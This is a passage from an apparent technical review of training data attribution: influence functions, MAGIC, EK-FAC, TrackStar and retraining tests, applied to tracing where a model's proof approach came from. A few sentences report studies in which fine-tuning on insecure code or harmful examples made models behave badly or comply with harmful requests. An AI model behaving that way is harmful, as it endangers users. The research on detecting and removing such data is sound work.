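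*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) avoids computing most of the gradients. It calculates gradient similarity for a few hundred or a few thousand examples and trains a small text encoder to reproduce the rankings. The encoder then scores other documents from their text alone, 35 times as fast as a gradient method on the original 4-billion-parameter model. The method leaves out the Hessian, and the encoder does much worse on kinds of text it wasn't trained on, so one trained on ordinary chat data would be a poor choice for tracing proofs. AirRep, an earlier encoder, was trained on the results of thousands of small training runs. Some of its training signal comes from sets of documents, so it can in principle account for redundancy, but setting it up takes a lot of compute because of those runs.

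### Choosing a method and a sample

The Bergson library, from the research group EleutherAI, includes MAGIC, SOURCE, TrackStar and EK-FAC. Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows. In their own test on a small model, MAGIC predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly, while the other three predicted them only weakly. For many queries, they recommend EK-FAC or TrackStar, because one stored set of gradients can be reused for every query. Bergson can also score documents as it reads them without storing their gradients, which saves disk space but requires processing all the documents again for each new query.

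Most studies save computation by scoring only part of the corpus, which is a serious limitation for someone looking for one source. A random sample of 5 million documents from OLMo 2 32B's 3.16 billion would have a 0.16% chance of including any particular paper. Grosse and colleagues instead used a keyword search and scored the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query. They warn that this biases the results because it excludes documents that share the query's ideas but not its words.

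Sindlinger and colleagues used a better design when they traced facts. They combined a fixed random sample of 5 million sentences with all the sentences they had identified as containing the fact. An investigator could similarly add every candidate from text searches, idea searches and experts to a random sample of documents. The investigator could then use the random documents to see how high a score can be by chance. If one of 5 million random documents outranks the suspected source, the full OLMo 2 corpus probably contains around 600 that would.

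### When the formula no longer describes removal

The derivation assumed that training reaches a minimum, that this minimum is the only one, and that the average loss curves upward in every direction around it (the Hessian is positive definite). Large neural networks violate all three assumptions. Developers stop training before it reaches a minimum, to save money and avoid overfitting. Many different parameter settings fit the data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions, and it can even curve downward in others. The curvature in a flat direction is zero, so computing H⁻¹ would require dividing by zero, and the formula is undefined, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out.

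To get around this, researchers replace the Hessian with a related matrix, the Gauss–Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature. They also add a constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction so that it is never zero. Damping also changes the estimate. With λ = 1, the predicted shift from removing the 9 would halve, from 1.67 to 0.83.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, broke down the difference between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts. Approximating the response by a straight line and solving the equations inexactly caused relatively little of it. Three other parts were larger:

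- Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum, whereas the formula considers only the area around the current parameters.
- Damping keeps the estimate close to those parameters.
- If training stopped early, running it again without the document also changes the model simply because it trains for longer.

Bae and colleagues concluded that the formula estimates the effect of adjusting the trained model rather than retraining it from scratch. The adjustment raises the model's loss on document d while keeping its predictions on the training data and its parameters close to their current values. They call the resulting change in the query the proximal Bregman response function. For a small image classifier, influence estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with this function and 0.01 with retraining from scratch.

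"If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?" argues that the new question is still good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled data. It is less suited to deciding whether a model copied an approach, because copying depends on what the model would do if it had never trained on the document. Under the new question, the model's predictions on every paraphrase of the document stay nearly fixed, so the answer can't show what would happen if the paraphrases were missing too. A high influence score therefore shows that the trained model handles the document and the query in related ways, which is a reason to test the effect of removing the document but not a substitute for that test.

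### Choosing the query

The formula differentiates a number, usually the log-probability of a passage given the text before it. If the passage is an entire proof, most of its tokens have nothing to do with the approach, because they state definitions, repeat notation or follow from the previous word. The gradients of these tokens still add to the passage's total gradient, so the top-ranked documents may be ones with similar formatting.

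A better query covers only the tokens that state the key step. For GPT-5's proof about parity checks, the context could be the problem and the proof up to the point where the polynomials appear, and the passage could be "apply the Chevalley–Warning theorem". Most of the gradient will probably still come from the first part of the name, because after "Chevalley" the model is almost certain to write "Warning", and a token predicted with near certainty has almost no gradient. The context shouldn't reveal the step. If it already includes the facts that the polynomials have low degree and that there are more variables than equations, the query measures how well the model can recall the theorem rather than how it arrived at the approach.

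A contrast can remove more of what the key step shares with other text. The investigator writes an alternative step that would be plausible at the same point, such as "apply the rank–nullity theorem", and subtracts its score from the score of the actual step:

contrast = score(d, actual step) − score(d, alternative step)

Suppose a textbook on coding theory scores 0.30 for both steps, and a paper that uses Chevalley–Warning scores 0.25 for the actual step and 0.05 for the alternative. The textbook ranks higher for the actual step alone, but the contrast between its two scores is 0, while the paper's is 0.20. Sindlinger and colleagues used such contrasts with pairs of sentences that differed only in the grammar or fact being traced. Two proof steps are harder to match. If one theorem is much more famous than the other, the contrast will partly reflect that difference in fame, so it makes sense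 to try several alternatives. If the scores are unnormalised, the contrast estimates a document's effect on the log of the ratio between the two steps' probabilities, but if they are normalised, it can only be used to rank documents.

Both kinds of query depend on one wording, but a model can express the same approach in many ways. Bergson can average the gradients of several versions. It can also build a query from many attempts by the model at the problem. Another model marks each attempt 1 if it uses the approach and 0 if it doesn't, and the attempt's weight is its mark minus the average mark. If four attempts out of ten use the approach, the average is 0.4, so those four get a weight of 0.6 and the other six get −0.4. The weighted sum of the attempts' gradients points in the direction that makes the approach more likely, whatever the wording.

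This most closely matches the counterfactual definition of copying. It works best when the approach is neither very rare nor almost certain. If the model uses the approach in only 2% of attempts, 100 attempts would provide about two positive examples, and one mistake by the judge could change which documents rank highest.

Influence functions require an open model that can produce the approach. An investigator could take a closed model's proof and compute the proof's gradient in an open model such as OLMo 2. The scores would show which documents make OLMo 2 more likely to write that proof, but the closed model may have learned it elsewhere.

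## What influence studies say about methods and facts

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared the documents that influence a model's factual answers with those that influence its solutions to simple mathematical problems. Problems of each type share a standard method and differ only in their numbers, so the study comes close to investigating where a model gets its approach.

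The study used two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, that had the same pretraining data, and a random sample of 5 million documents from that data. Each document was 512 tokens long, for a total of about 2.5 billion tokens. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions. Half of the reasoning questions required finding the slope of a line through two points. The other half were arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model and linear equations for the larger one. Each model could solve at least 80% of problems of the types it was given.

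Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC to score every document in the sample against every response, including the model's reasoning steps. They divided each score by the negative logarithm of the response's probability, so that long or surprising responses didn't get higher scores for that reason alone. They also wrote control questions that look like the real ones but that the model could answer without recalling or calculating anything. In one, they told the model that a line has a slope of −22 and then asked for the slope.

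### What the top-ranked documents contained

Each question produces 5 million scores, one per document. If the same documents help with two questions, the two lists of scores correlate. For each type of question, the table counts the pairs with a higher correlation than any between a question of that type and an unrelated question.

| Type of question | Model | Pairs above that level |
|---|---|---|
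| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 |
| Two-step sums | 7B | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 |
| Facts | 7B | 5 of 780 |
| Facts | 35B | 0 of 780 |

For the smaller model, the average correlation between two slope questions was 0.32, compared with 0.05 between the slope questions and the control question about −22. So a document that helps with one slope question tends to help with others, even when the numbers differ. Linear equations are the exception, and Ruis and colleagues think superficial similarities explain most of the correlation there.

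For 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, at least one of the 500 highest-ranked documents stated the answer. The larger model's questions were more obscure (one asked when the Beinecke Library opened), which may explain the lower figure. For reasoning questions, Ruis and colleagues counted an answer as present even if its steps were in separate documents, such as "7 − 4 = 3" in one and "3 × 7 = 21" in another. They found answers to only two of the smaller model's reasoning questions and none of the larger model's.

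The top documents for slope questions often contained the method instead. At least one document showing how to calculate a slope was in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions for the smaller model and all 20 for the larger one. There were 20 such documents, including a JavaScript function for finding the equation of a line and a multiple-choice question about the slope formula. Similarly, one worksheet on the order of operations ranked in the top ten for 11 of the 20 two-step sums.

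Code was also overrepresented among the top documents for reasoning. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, supplied at least ten times as many of these documents as its share of the training data would predict, and other code sources supplied about twice as many. But code was similarly common among the documents with the most negative scores, and it was also overrepresented for the control questions. It may simply have strong effects, in both directions, on any step-by-step response. Ruis and colleagues leave open which properties of code matter.

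### Whether the models generalised

Ruis and colleagues infer that the models apply a procedure learned from many documents that demonstrate it, rather than retrieving worked answers. They point out that the same documents influence the models' responses to many questions, that documents containing the answers rarely rank among the most influential, and that each document usually has less influence on reasoning than on recalling facts.

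This is evidence about the models' answers more than about their approaches. The models could calculate a slope for points they had never seen, but the formula was in documents ranked among the most influential. Someone tracing the approach would conclude that the models probably learned it from training data, so the study doesn't show that models derive methods independently.

Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the inference also depends on what was in the sample. The models might rely on a few rare documents that the sample missed. A random sample of this size can include several documents that explain a widely taught method, but it would almost certainly miss the one paper behind a research proof.

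Ruis and colleagues reply that the sample did contain answers, but that they ranked low. When they searched part of it, they found steps for 13 of the 20 two-step sums in documents outside the top 500. For example, a page containing "4+5=9" ranked 2,140th for (5 + 4) × 2. But they found only three such steps for slopes and linear equations, so the evidence for this reply comes mostly from the sums.

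Even for the sums, the answers might rank low because they are too easy. A model that reliably solves these problems is probably almost certain that 5 + 4 is 9, so the answer would add very little to the query's gradient, and most of the gradient would come from less predictable tokens, such as the wording of the steps. The documents that taught the model to add may also have had their effect much earlier in training. Lee and colleagues found that influence can change sign during training, but Ruis and colleagues used only the finished models.

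The layout of the working also affects the correlations. Some of the highest were between responses that were identical except for their numbers. Another pair of slope questions had the same answer and nearly the same working, but their correlation was only 0.55, apparently because one response had fewer line breaks. The control questions help rule out an effect of the topic alone, but their responses don't include the full calculation, so they can't separate the method from the usual way of writing it down. Sindlinger and colleagues object more generally that a high score may come from a feature that merely accompanies the one of interest.

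A better test would use problems with two standard methods, such as pairs of linear equations, which can be solved by substitution or elimination. If documents that demonstrate substitution had more influence on solutions by substitution than on equally neat solutions by elimination, the influence scores would reflect the method itself.

### Low scores for text the model memorised

Low influence per document can also result from redundancy. In a 2023 study of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, Grosse and colleagues looked for the documents that led the largest model to complete Tolstoy's sentence about happy and unhappy families. The top 100 all contained nearly identical text, so the method had found the right material. But the top document they show scored only 0.009, meaning that another copy would make the completion less than 1% more likely.

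The model had obviously memorised the sentence, but no single copy had much influence. The slope formula must also appear in very many documents, so influence would be spread thinly across them whether the model had generalised from varied demonstrations or memorised the formula from many copies.

Influence wasn't always more spread out for reasoning, either. For Cohere's larger model, the highest-ranked documents held a slightly larger share of the total positive influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. One would expect the opposite if reasoning drew on more documents. Noise may be responsible, because in the most concentrated case, a question about slope, the top document was a web page about a 1946 lunar eclipse.

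Experiments that change the training data give more direct evidence that models can learn general procedures. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that training models on abstract, structured data before ordinary text improved what they then learned from language, code and mathematics. A model's ability to propose an approach may therefore depend partly on data that nobody would recognise as a source.

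### Abstraction and word order

Grosse and colleagues had already found that influence on most responses was spread over many documents. They plotted the influence scores for eight queries. A score of 1 would mean that another copy of a document makes the response 2.7 times as likely, and no document scored that high. Scores above 0.1 (an increase of about 10%) were rare. The distribution was still very uneven. In their 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of documents had between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. That 1% contained tens of thousands of documents, since they scanned millions.

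They also looked for copying in the responses of an early AI assistant. Apart from famous quotations and passages chosen to test memorisation, they found no clear case in which it had copied a whole sentence or the flow of ideas in a paragraph. They relied on their keyword search for this check, so they could have missed a thorough paraphrase. The models they analysed were also smaller than the one that wrote the responses.

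The influential documents became more abstractly related to the query as models grew. One query was a school problem about a girl who sells hair clips to her friends. A top document for a model with 810 million parameters was a legal text about the clips that hold up a lift, while one for the model with 52 billion was a passage that calculates the average number of friends in a group. Another query was a binary search program with meaningless variable names. The small model's top documents included text repeating the letters A, B and C, and the large model's included a binary search in Java with normal variable names.

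Larger models also showed more influence across languages. Grosse and colleagues translated two queries into Korean and Turkish and measured how much the English documents that ranked highest for the originals influenced the translations. The influence was almost zero in the smallest model but grew with model size. In a large enough model, influence scores could therefore lead to a source that a text search would miss because the source is in another language.

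Most of the influence was in the middle layers for mathematics and programming queries, and in the upper layers for memorised quotations. When Grosse and colleagues counted only the middle layers, the most influential documents tended to share a theme with the query instead of its words. For a query about the consumer price index, the top document discussed several economic indicators without naming that index. An investigator tracing an approach could try the same restriction, although nobody has shown that it finds the source of a method more reliably.

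The influence scores were surprisingly sensitive to word order. Grosse and colleagues invented a country and measured how much various sentences would influence a model to complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with "Zorald Pfaff". Sentences that mentioned the office before the name had high scores, even when reworded. Sentences that put the name first scored much lower, and deleting the office from them made no difference, so their remaining influence came from the name alone. For a translation from English to Mandarin, documents with the English first had far more influence than the same documents with the order reversed.

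This could hide the source of a proof. A paper might first name the Chevalley–Warning theorem and then the bound it gives on parity checks, while a model's proof describes the checks first and names the theorem later. The paper could get a low score for that step even though it contains the approach. An investigator could write the query in both orders and compare the results. Grosse and colleagues also caution that the effect concerns influence scores, and that full training may let a model generalise across word orders in ways the scores don't capture.

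### Containing a fact and changing a prediction

Chang and colleagues measured separately whether a document states a fact and whether it affects the model's prediction. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on two passes through the English part of C4, which has 160 billion tokens, and tested it on 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. They ranked documents with their gradient method, TrackStar, and with BM25, which matches text only by shared words, and checked whether the top documents stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a top-ranked document and recorded how much more likely the correct answer became.

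BM25 was better at finding documents that state the fact, but TrackStar's documents raised the probability of the answer more. Many of TrackStar's top documents also stated the fact. Others strengthened the model's expectations about common names or the kind of answer a question needs. For example, a list of American colleges that omits Carleton might still make "USA" a more likely answer to a question about Carleton.

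The extra training step is an imperfect test of cause because it measures how much the model would still gain from a document, rather than how much it gained during the original training. If the model had already learned a fact thoroughly from a page, training on that page again might change the model very little.

Finding a few relevant documents in a huge collection is also much harder than finding them in a small test set. In one experiment, Chang and colleagues searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, of which an average of 2.5 stated each fact. They scored each method by averaging, over all the facts, 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence. TRAK, an earlier gradient method, scored 0.401 when each query had only 300 distractors, but 0.001 on the full collection, which is equivalent to ranking the first correct sentence 1,000th every time. A method that works on a short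 list of candidates may therefore fail on a whole corpus, although TrackStar did much better than TRAK.

With larger models and more training, the influential documents were more likely to state the fact. This is compatible with the finding by Grosse and colleagues that influence becomes more abstract as models grow, since the two results could both come from larger models depending less on shared words and more on content. The relevant content for a fact is a statement of it, while for a problem it may be the solution to a similar problem.

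For an approach, the two measures can combine in four ways:

| | High influence score | Low influence score |
|---|---|---|
| **Contains the approach** | A likely source, worth testing by removal | One of many copies, or a document the model didn't need |
| **Doesn't contain the approach** | May supply an ingredient, or share only notation or layout | Probably irrelevant |

Under the counterfactual definition of copying, a source must both contain the approach and affect the output. A search for similar ideas can establish only that a document contains the approach, and an influence score only estimates the document's effect, so neither is enough alone.

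Matlin and colleagues use "contributive attribution" for tracing how data shaped a model, and "corroborative attribution" for finding sources that support an output. Developers don't always distinguish the two. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model called Steerling, whose "training data attribution" feature retrieves the training passages with the most similar internal representations to each part of a response. These passages may be useful to read, but their similarity doesn't show that the model would have responded differently if it hadn't been trained on them.

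### Scoring a concept instead of a response

An ordinary influence query covers one particular response, so documents can rank highly because they share its wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, use a concept inside the model as the query instead. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction v in these activations that corresponds to a concept, for example by training a simple classifier to separate text with the concept from text without it. The strength of the concept in a text q is then the dot product of v with the activations:

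c(q) = v · a(q)

The influence of a document d on the concept replaces the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of c:

concept influence of d = −∇c(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on d. A positive score means that giving d more weight would strengthen the concept.

Kowal and colleagues tested this on fine-tuning data, such as poor medical advice and insecure code, that makes models behave badly in general. They scored each example for its influence on a concept such as "evil", removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the bad behaviour more than removing the examples chosen by ordinary influence functions.

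Kowal and colleagues also tried a shortcut that measures only how strongly each example activates the concept, v · a(d). It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method, and in many tests it did about as well as ordinary influence functions. But the shortcut measures whether an example contains the concept, not whether training on it changes the model. They note that it can give a high score to an example that resembles what the model would already write, even though training on that example would have little effect.

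To trace the parity-check proof this way, an investigator could collect proofs that turn a combinatorial problem into polynomials, along with similar proofs that don't, and look for a direction that separates them. The query would then no longer depend on one wording of the key step. But the direction might represent algebra in general, or just its notation. "Evil" is a broad trait that affects many responses, and it is unclear whether a model represents a particular proof strategy as a single direction. Even if it does, the top documents might be where the model learned to use polynomials in combinatorics rather than where it learned this proof.

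### Research-level approaches

None of these studies traced a research-level approach to a single document. Their mathematical problems were at school level, and their programs were standard algorithms. Matlin and colleagues cite other work that found a similar contrast between memorised knowledge and more general reasoning, but a contrast between types of question can't show where a particular proof came from.

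These studies also leave out the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, a training stage that matters for current reasoning models. Ruis, Grosse, Chang and their colleagues scored pretraining documents, and Kowal and colleagues scored fine-tuning examples.

Ruis and colleagues' results give reason for caution about using an open model as a substitute when investigating a closed one. Their two models came from the same company and had the same pretraining data, yet for the 36 questions that both answered, the average correlation between the models' document scores was 0.02. When asked for the capital of Belgium, they gave word-for-word the same response, but the correlation was only 0.19.

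The models' rankings overlapped more for the slope method. Of the 20 documents that showed how to calculate a slope, 18 ranked in the top 100 for the smaller model and 8 for the larger, so at least 6 ranked there for both. A substitute model might therefore help find documents that teach a common method, but it would be a poor guide to which document another model had relied on.

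## Checking influence scores by retraining

The direct way to check an influence score is to remove the document, or a group of documents, and retrain the model. Two studies from late 2026 did this with small models, and both relied mainly on grammar. Researchers can sort a corpus by grammatical construction much more reliably than by proof strategy, because a sentence either contains a given construction or it doesn't.

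### Splitting a corpus by what it teaches

Sindlinger and colleagues chose a target, such as a grammatical pattern, and trained one model on their whole corpus and a second on only the sentences without the target. They tested both on pairs of sentences that differ only in the target, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". If only the first model gives the correct sentence a higher probability, it probably learned the difference from the removed sentences. For these pairs, they computed influence scores in the first model and checked how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the target.

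The GPT-2-type models were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Besides reflexives, the patterns were quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars"), words like "anymore" that need a negation or a question, and word order in questions ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"). With 5.6 billion tokens, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on reflexives from 75% to 50% (chance level) and on words like "anymore" from 86% to 54%. Accuracy on quantifiers after "there" fell only from 98% to 91%, perhaps because the filter missed about a fifth of the relevant sentences.

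The table shows how often a top-ten sentence for the largest model contained the target, and how many test pairs only one of the two models got right. K-FAC is EK-FAC without its final correction.

| Pattern | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | Only the full model right | Only the filtered model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% | 69 | 1 |
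| Words like "anymore" | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% | 33 | 1 |
| Word order in questions | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% | 191 | 49 |
| Reflexives | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% | 354 | 103 |

K-FAC did best on all four patterns. BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, where searching for the word "himself" is enough to find the target. It also matched K-FAC on word order in questions but did worse on the other two patterns. The amount of training data made little difference except on reflexives, where the methods found the target more often in the models trained on less text.

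The facts came from a benchmark of 7,731 relations, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and only those whose two names occur together in at least ten training sentences were kept. Removing every sentence with both names, and sentences with just one of them if that name was fairly rare, lowered the share of facts that a model trained on Wikipedia got right from 20.5% to 17.3%. TrackStar did best on this test, but only 26% of its top-ten sentences contained both names, and 35% for a model trained on a different corpus. Those percentages are still far above chance, because each fact's sentences were mixed in with 5 million others.

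The last column of the table suggests that the failure is partly due to the test. Losing the relevant sentences shouldn't help a model, so the pairs that only the filtered model got right must come from side effects or luck. On Wikipedia, the full model got 261 facts right that the filtered model got wrong, and the reverse happened for 158. If luck works equally often in both directions, more than half of the 261 may have changed for reasons unrelated to the missing sentences, in which case those sentences contained no source to find for them. Sindlinger and colleagues explain some of the gains by competition between answers. For example, with "Warsaw" gone from the training data, the model can correctly answer "Prague" when asked for the capital of the Czech Republic.

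### What ranked highly without containing the target

Most of the other top-ranked sentences for grammar were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model predict "The boy hurt himself" because the pronoun agrees with the subject in both.

For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top-ten sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned just one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Some of the single-name sentences may be causes, since the researchers had also removed many such sentences but didn't count them as hits. Others look like artefacts of the method. About 22% of the top-ten sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Because the scores are normalised, a single name counts for more in a very short text. Similarly, in a search for the source of GPT-5's parity-check proof, an index entry reading "Chevalley–Warning theorem, 212" might outrank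 a paper that uses the theorem.

When a top-ranked sentence did contain the target, it usually contained the same word, as did 96% of the hits for reflexives in the largest model. Influence scores might likewise favour documents that name the same theorem over those that make the same argument under another name.

The percentages in the table come from contrasting the correct sentence with the incorrect one. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked about as well for facts, "there" and word order in questions, but much worse for reflexives and words like "anymore". This supports using a contrast when tracing a proof's key step.

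### Removing the sentences with the highest scores

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) chose what to remove by its influence score, not by its content as Sindlinger and colleagues did. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and used EK-FAC to score every sentence for its influence on 15 grammatical patterns. Earlier work had shown that models can learn many patterns without seeing an example, so for each pattern, Dai and colleagues set aside the sentences that contain it and looked at what else the models had learned from.

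For each pattern, they removed the 60,000 highest-ranked remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained the model from the same starting parameters, with the remaining data in the same order, and tested it on sentence pairs they hadn't used for scoring. In other runs, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, or the 60,000 that BM25 ranked highest. Here are the average accuracies for four of the patterns:

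| Pattern | Nothing removed | Random | BM25 | High influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This store", not "this stores" | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Reflexives after a relative clause | 59.1% | 62.1% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| "Ever" after "only" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |

For every pattern and every model, removing the high-influence sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, by a median of 12 percentage points. Removing a pattern's own high-influence sentences lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another pattern's lowered it by 0.3. This is good evidence that influence scores can identify a group of documents that affects a model's accuracy, including documents that a word search would miss.

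Simple forgetting does not explain the 6.3% in the last row, because a model that had failed to learn the pattern would get about half the pairs right. This one nearly always preferred the wrong sentence, probably because the removal took away text that favoured the right answer and left text that favoured the wrong one. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that for patterns the models had barely learned, the removal may only have shifted a preference about the templates used in the test.

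The removed sentences tended to share part of the pattern's structure. One test sentence was "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", and a highly ranked training sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." The training sentence has no relative clause, but its reflexive also has to agree with a subject that comes before another noun. Across the 11 patterns where this comparison was possible, the removed sentences met the structural conditions a median of 4.7 times as often as random sentences, although their vocabulary was only slightly closer to that of the test sentences.

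A model might learn a proof strategy in a similar way, from many proofs that each contain a part of it. Removing the one paper with the whole strategy could then have little effect.

The experiment provides little evidence about any single sentence. For two of the patterns, Dai and colleagues found that removing only the top 20,000 sentences produced about 60% of the extra damage of removing all 60,000, so the order within the group is somewhat informative. But for "this store", an extra loss of 8.6 points spread over 60,000 sentences averages 0.00014 points each. Dai and colleagues also caution that their results don't show that the scores predict the size of an effect.

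Checking the scores took far more computation than calculating them. Training all 275 models, including 270 for the removal tests, used about 5,700 GPU-hours. The scoring used 190 hours on slower chips.

### Random variation between training runs

The amount of random variation between training runs depends on the test. Dai and colleagues' five original models differed only in their starting parameters. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.5 points on "this store" but 8.7 points on "It's herself who Karen criticized".

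Such variation makes the effect of a single document hard to measure. Suppose models propose an approach in 40% of attempts on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between training runs, and leaving out one paper lowers the average to 38%. With n runs of each kind, the standard error of the measured difference is:

standard error = 5 × √(2/n)

With one run with the paper and one without, the uncertainty in the difference is 7 points, so the result would provide almost no evidence about a 2-point effect. Reducing the uncertainty to 1 point would take 50 runs of each kind.

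Randomness also limits how accurate any attribution method can be. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected error of a prediction into two parts:

average squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance between runs

A better method can reduce the first part but not the second.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) includes this variation in the analysis by studying how a document changes the whole distribution of outcomes over random retrainings. Suppose every model trained with a certain paper proposes the approach 40% of the time. Without the paper, half of the models propose it 80% of the time and the other half never do. The average is 40% either way, so comparing averages would show no effect, even though the paper greatly changes what individual models do.

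Sindlinger and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the effect of leaving out one document depends heavily on randomness in retraining. They acknowledge that they used only one random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Their full and filtered models started from the same parameters but were trained on the documents in different orders, so chance could have changed some of the test results they used to select their queries.

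### How accurate MAGIC's predictions are

MAGIC avoids the problem by fixing the starting parameters and data order. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by removing a random 1% of the training examples, retraining, and comparing the actual loss on a test example with the predicted loss. They repeated this for different random subsets. The rank correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a Google language model they fine-tuned on example instructions. Existing methods reached 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma.

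So MAGIC can predict how removing training data affects a neural network with 2 billion parameters, at least during fine-tuning. Methods that use less compute give weak results partly because of their approximations. However, the test removes a random 1% of the dataset, so it measures whether MAGIC predicts the combined effect of many examples, rather than the effect of removing each one separately. It also rarely tests redundancy, because a random 1% has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including both copies of a document that appears twice.

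MAGIC's pass back through training takes a lot of compute, but *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* points out that one pass can handle any weighted combination of queries. An investigator could therefore combine 100 of a model's attempts at a problem, or subtract an alternative proof step from the actual one, and still need only one pass. The paper also describes ways to estimate separate scores for many queries with fewer passes than queries. These methods work better than existing alternatives on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

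### Earlier criticism and the replies to it

The best-known negative result comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. They fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters on small datasets with known categories, and checked how often the training example with the highest score was in the same category as the test example. These are the results for Llama 2:

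| Dataset | Influence and gradient methods | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 27–33% | 88.5% |
| Sentence transformations | 14–39% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 98–99% | 100% |

Representation similarity compares the model's internal activations on two texts and needs no gradients. Li and colleagues concluded that influence functions perform poorly in most settings, and gave three reasons. First, damping can overwhelm the Hessian, which reduces the method to gradient similarity. Second, fine-tuning may not converge to a clear minimum. Third, parameter changes may not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless and on harmful examples moved the parameters equally far, but only the harmful examples made the model comply with most harmful requests.

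The third reason is weaker than it looks. The influence formula multiplies the shift in the parameters by the query's gradient, so two shifts of equal length can have very different predicted effects if their directions differ. As for the first reason, Sindlinger and colleagues later found that K-FAC beat gradient similarity on all four grammatical patterns, so an approximate Hessian can help.

The test also assumes that examples in the same category are the most influential. Li and colleagues partly checked this by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. Representation similarity selected better examples for emotions and sentence transformations. But examples can be good for training a new model even if the old model didn't depend on them.

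The arithmetic dataset, whose categories are types of calculation, comes closest to tracing an approach. Every method did well on it, but problems of the same type probably also share much of their wording, so the result doesn't show that the scores respond to the method of calculation.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on several tasks and found that none was best at all of them. One task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. It became much harder when the harmless examples included safe responses to similar requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score of LESS, a gradient method, fell from 0.63 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect, and that of representation similarity fell from 0.99 to 0.59. A classifier built to recognise unsafe text stayed at about 0.82. The attribution methods were apparently responding to the style of the examples as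 well as their content. Similarly, a paper that tries and rejects a proof strategy could score about as high as one that uses it successfully.

Influence methods did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues replaced some names in the supporting examples with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that shared words were less useful for finding the examples. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the top 50 results from gradient similarity contained 49% of the supporting examples on average, compared with 31% for BM25. BM25 had found more of the relevant text in earlier tests, and the altered names probably explain the difference. For the 8-billion-parameter model, representation similarity did as well as gradient similarity, at 63%. Jiao and colleagues also removed the examples that each method ranked highest and retrained the models. Factual predictions changed most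 when they removed the examples ranked highest by the attribution methods.

### When removing a group doesn't work

Removing a large group of highly ranked documents doesn't always have a large effect. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zachary Coalson and colleagues (2025) tried to make a 160-million-parameter model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic text reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

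The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues then subtracted the gradients of non-toxic queries and, instead of deleting documents, penalised small clusters of high-scoring tokens during training. This made the model 4 to 10 times less toxic. Dai and colleagues' successful removals had also used contrasts and small units. They scored single sentences for their influence on the difference between a right and a wrong version. To trace a proof, an investigator should therefore score a paper's individual passages against a contrasted query before trusting the score of the whole paper.

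### From grammar and facts to approaches

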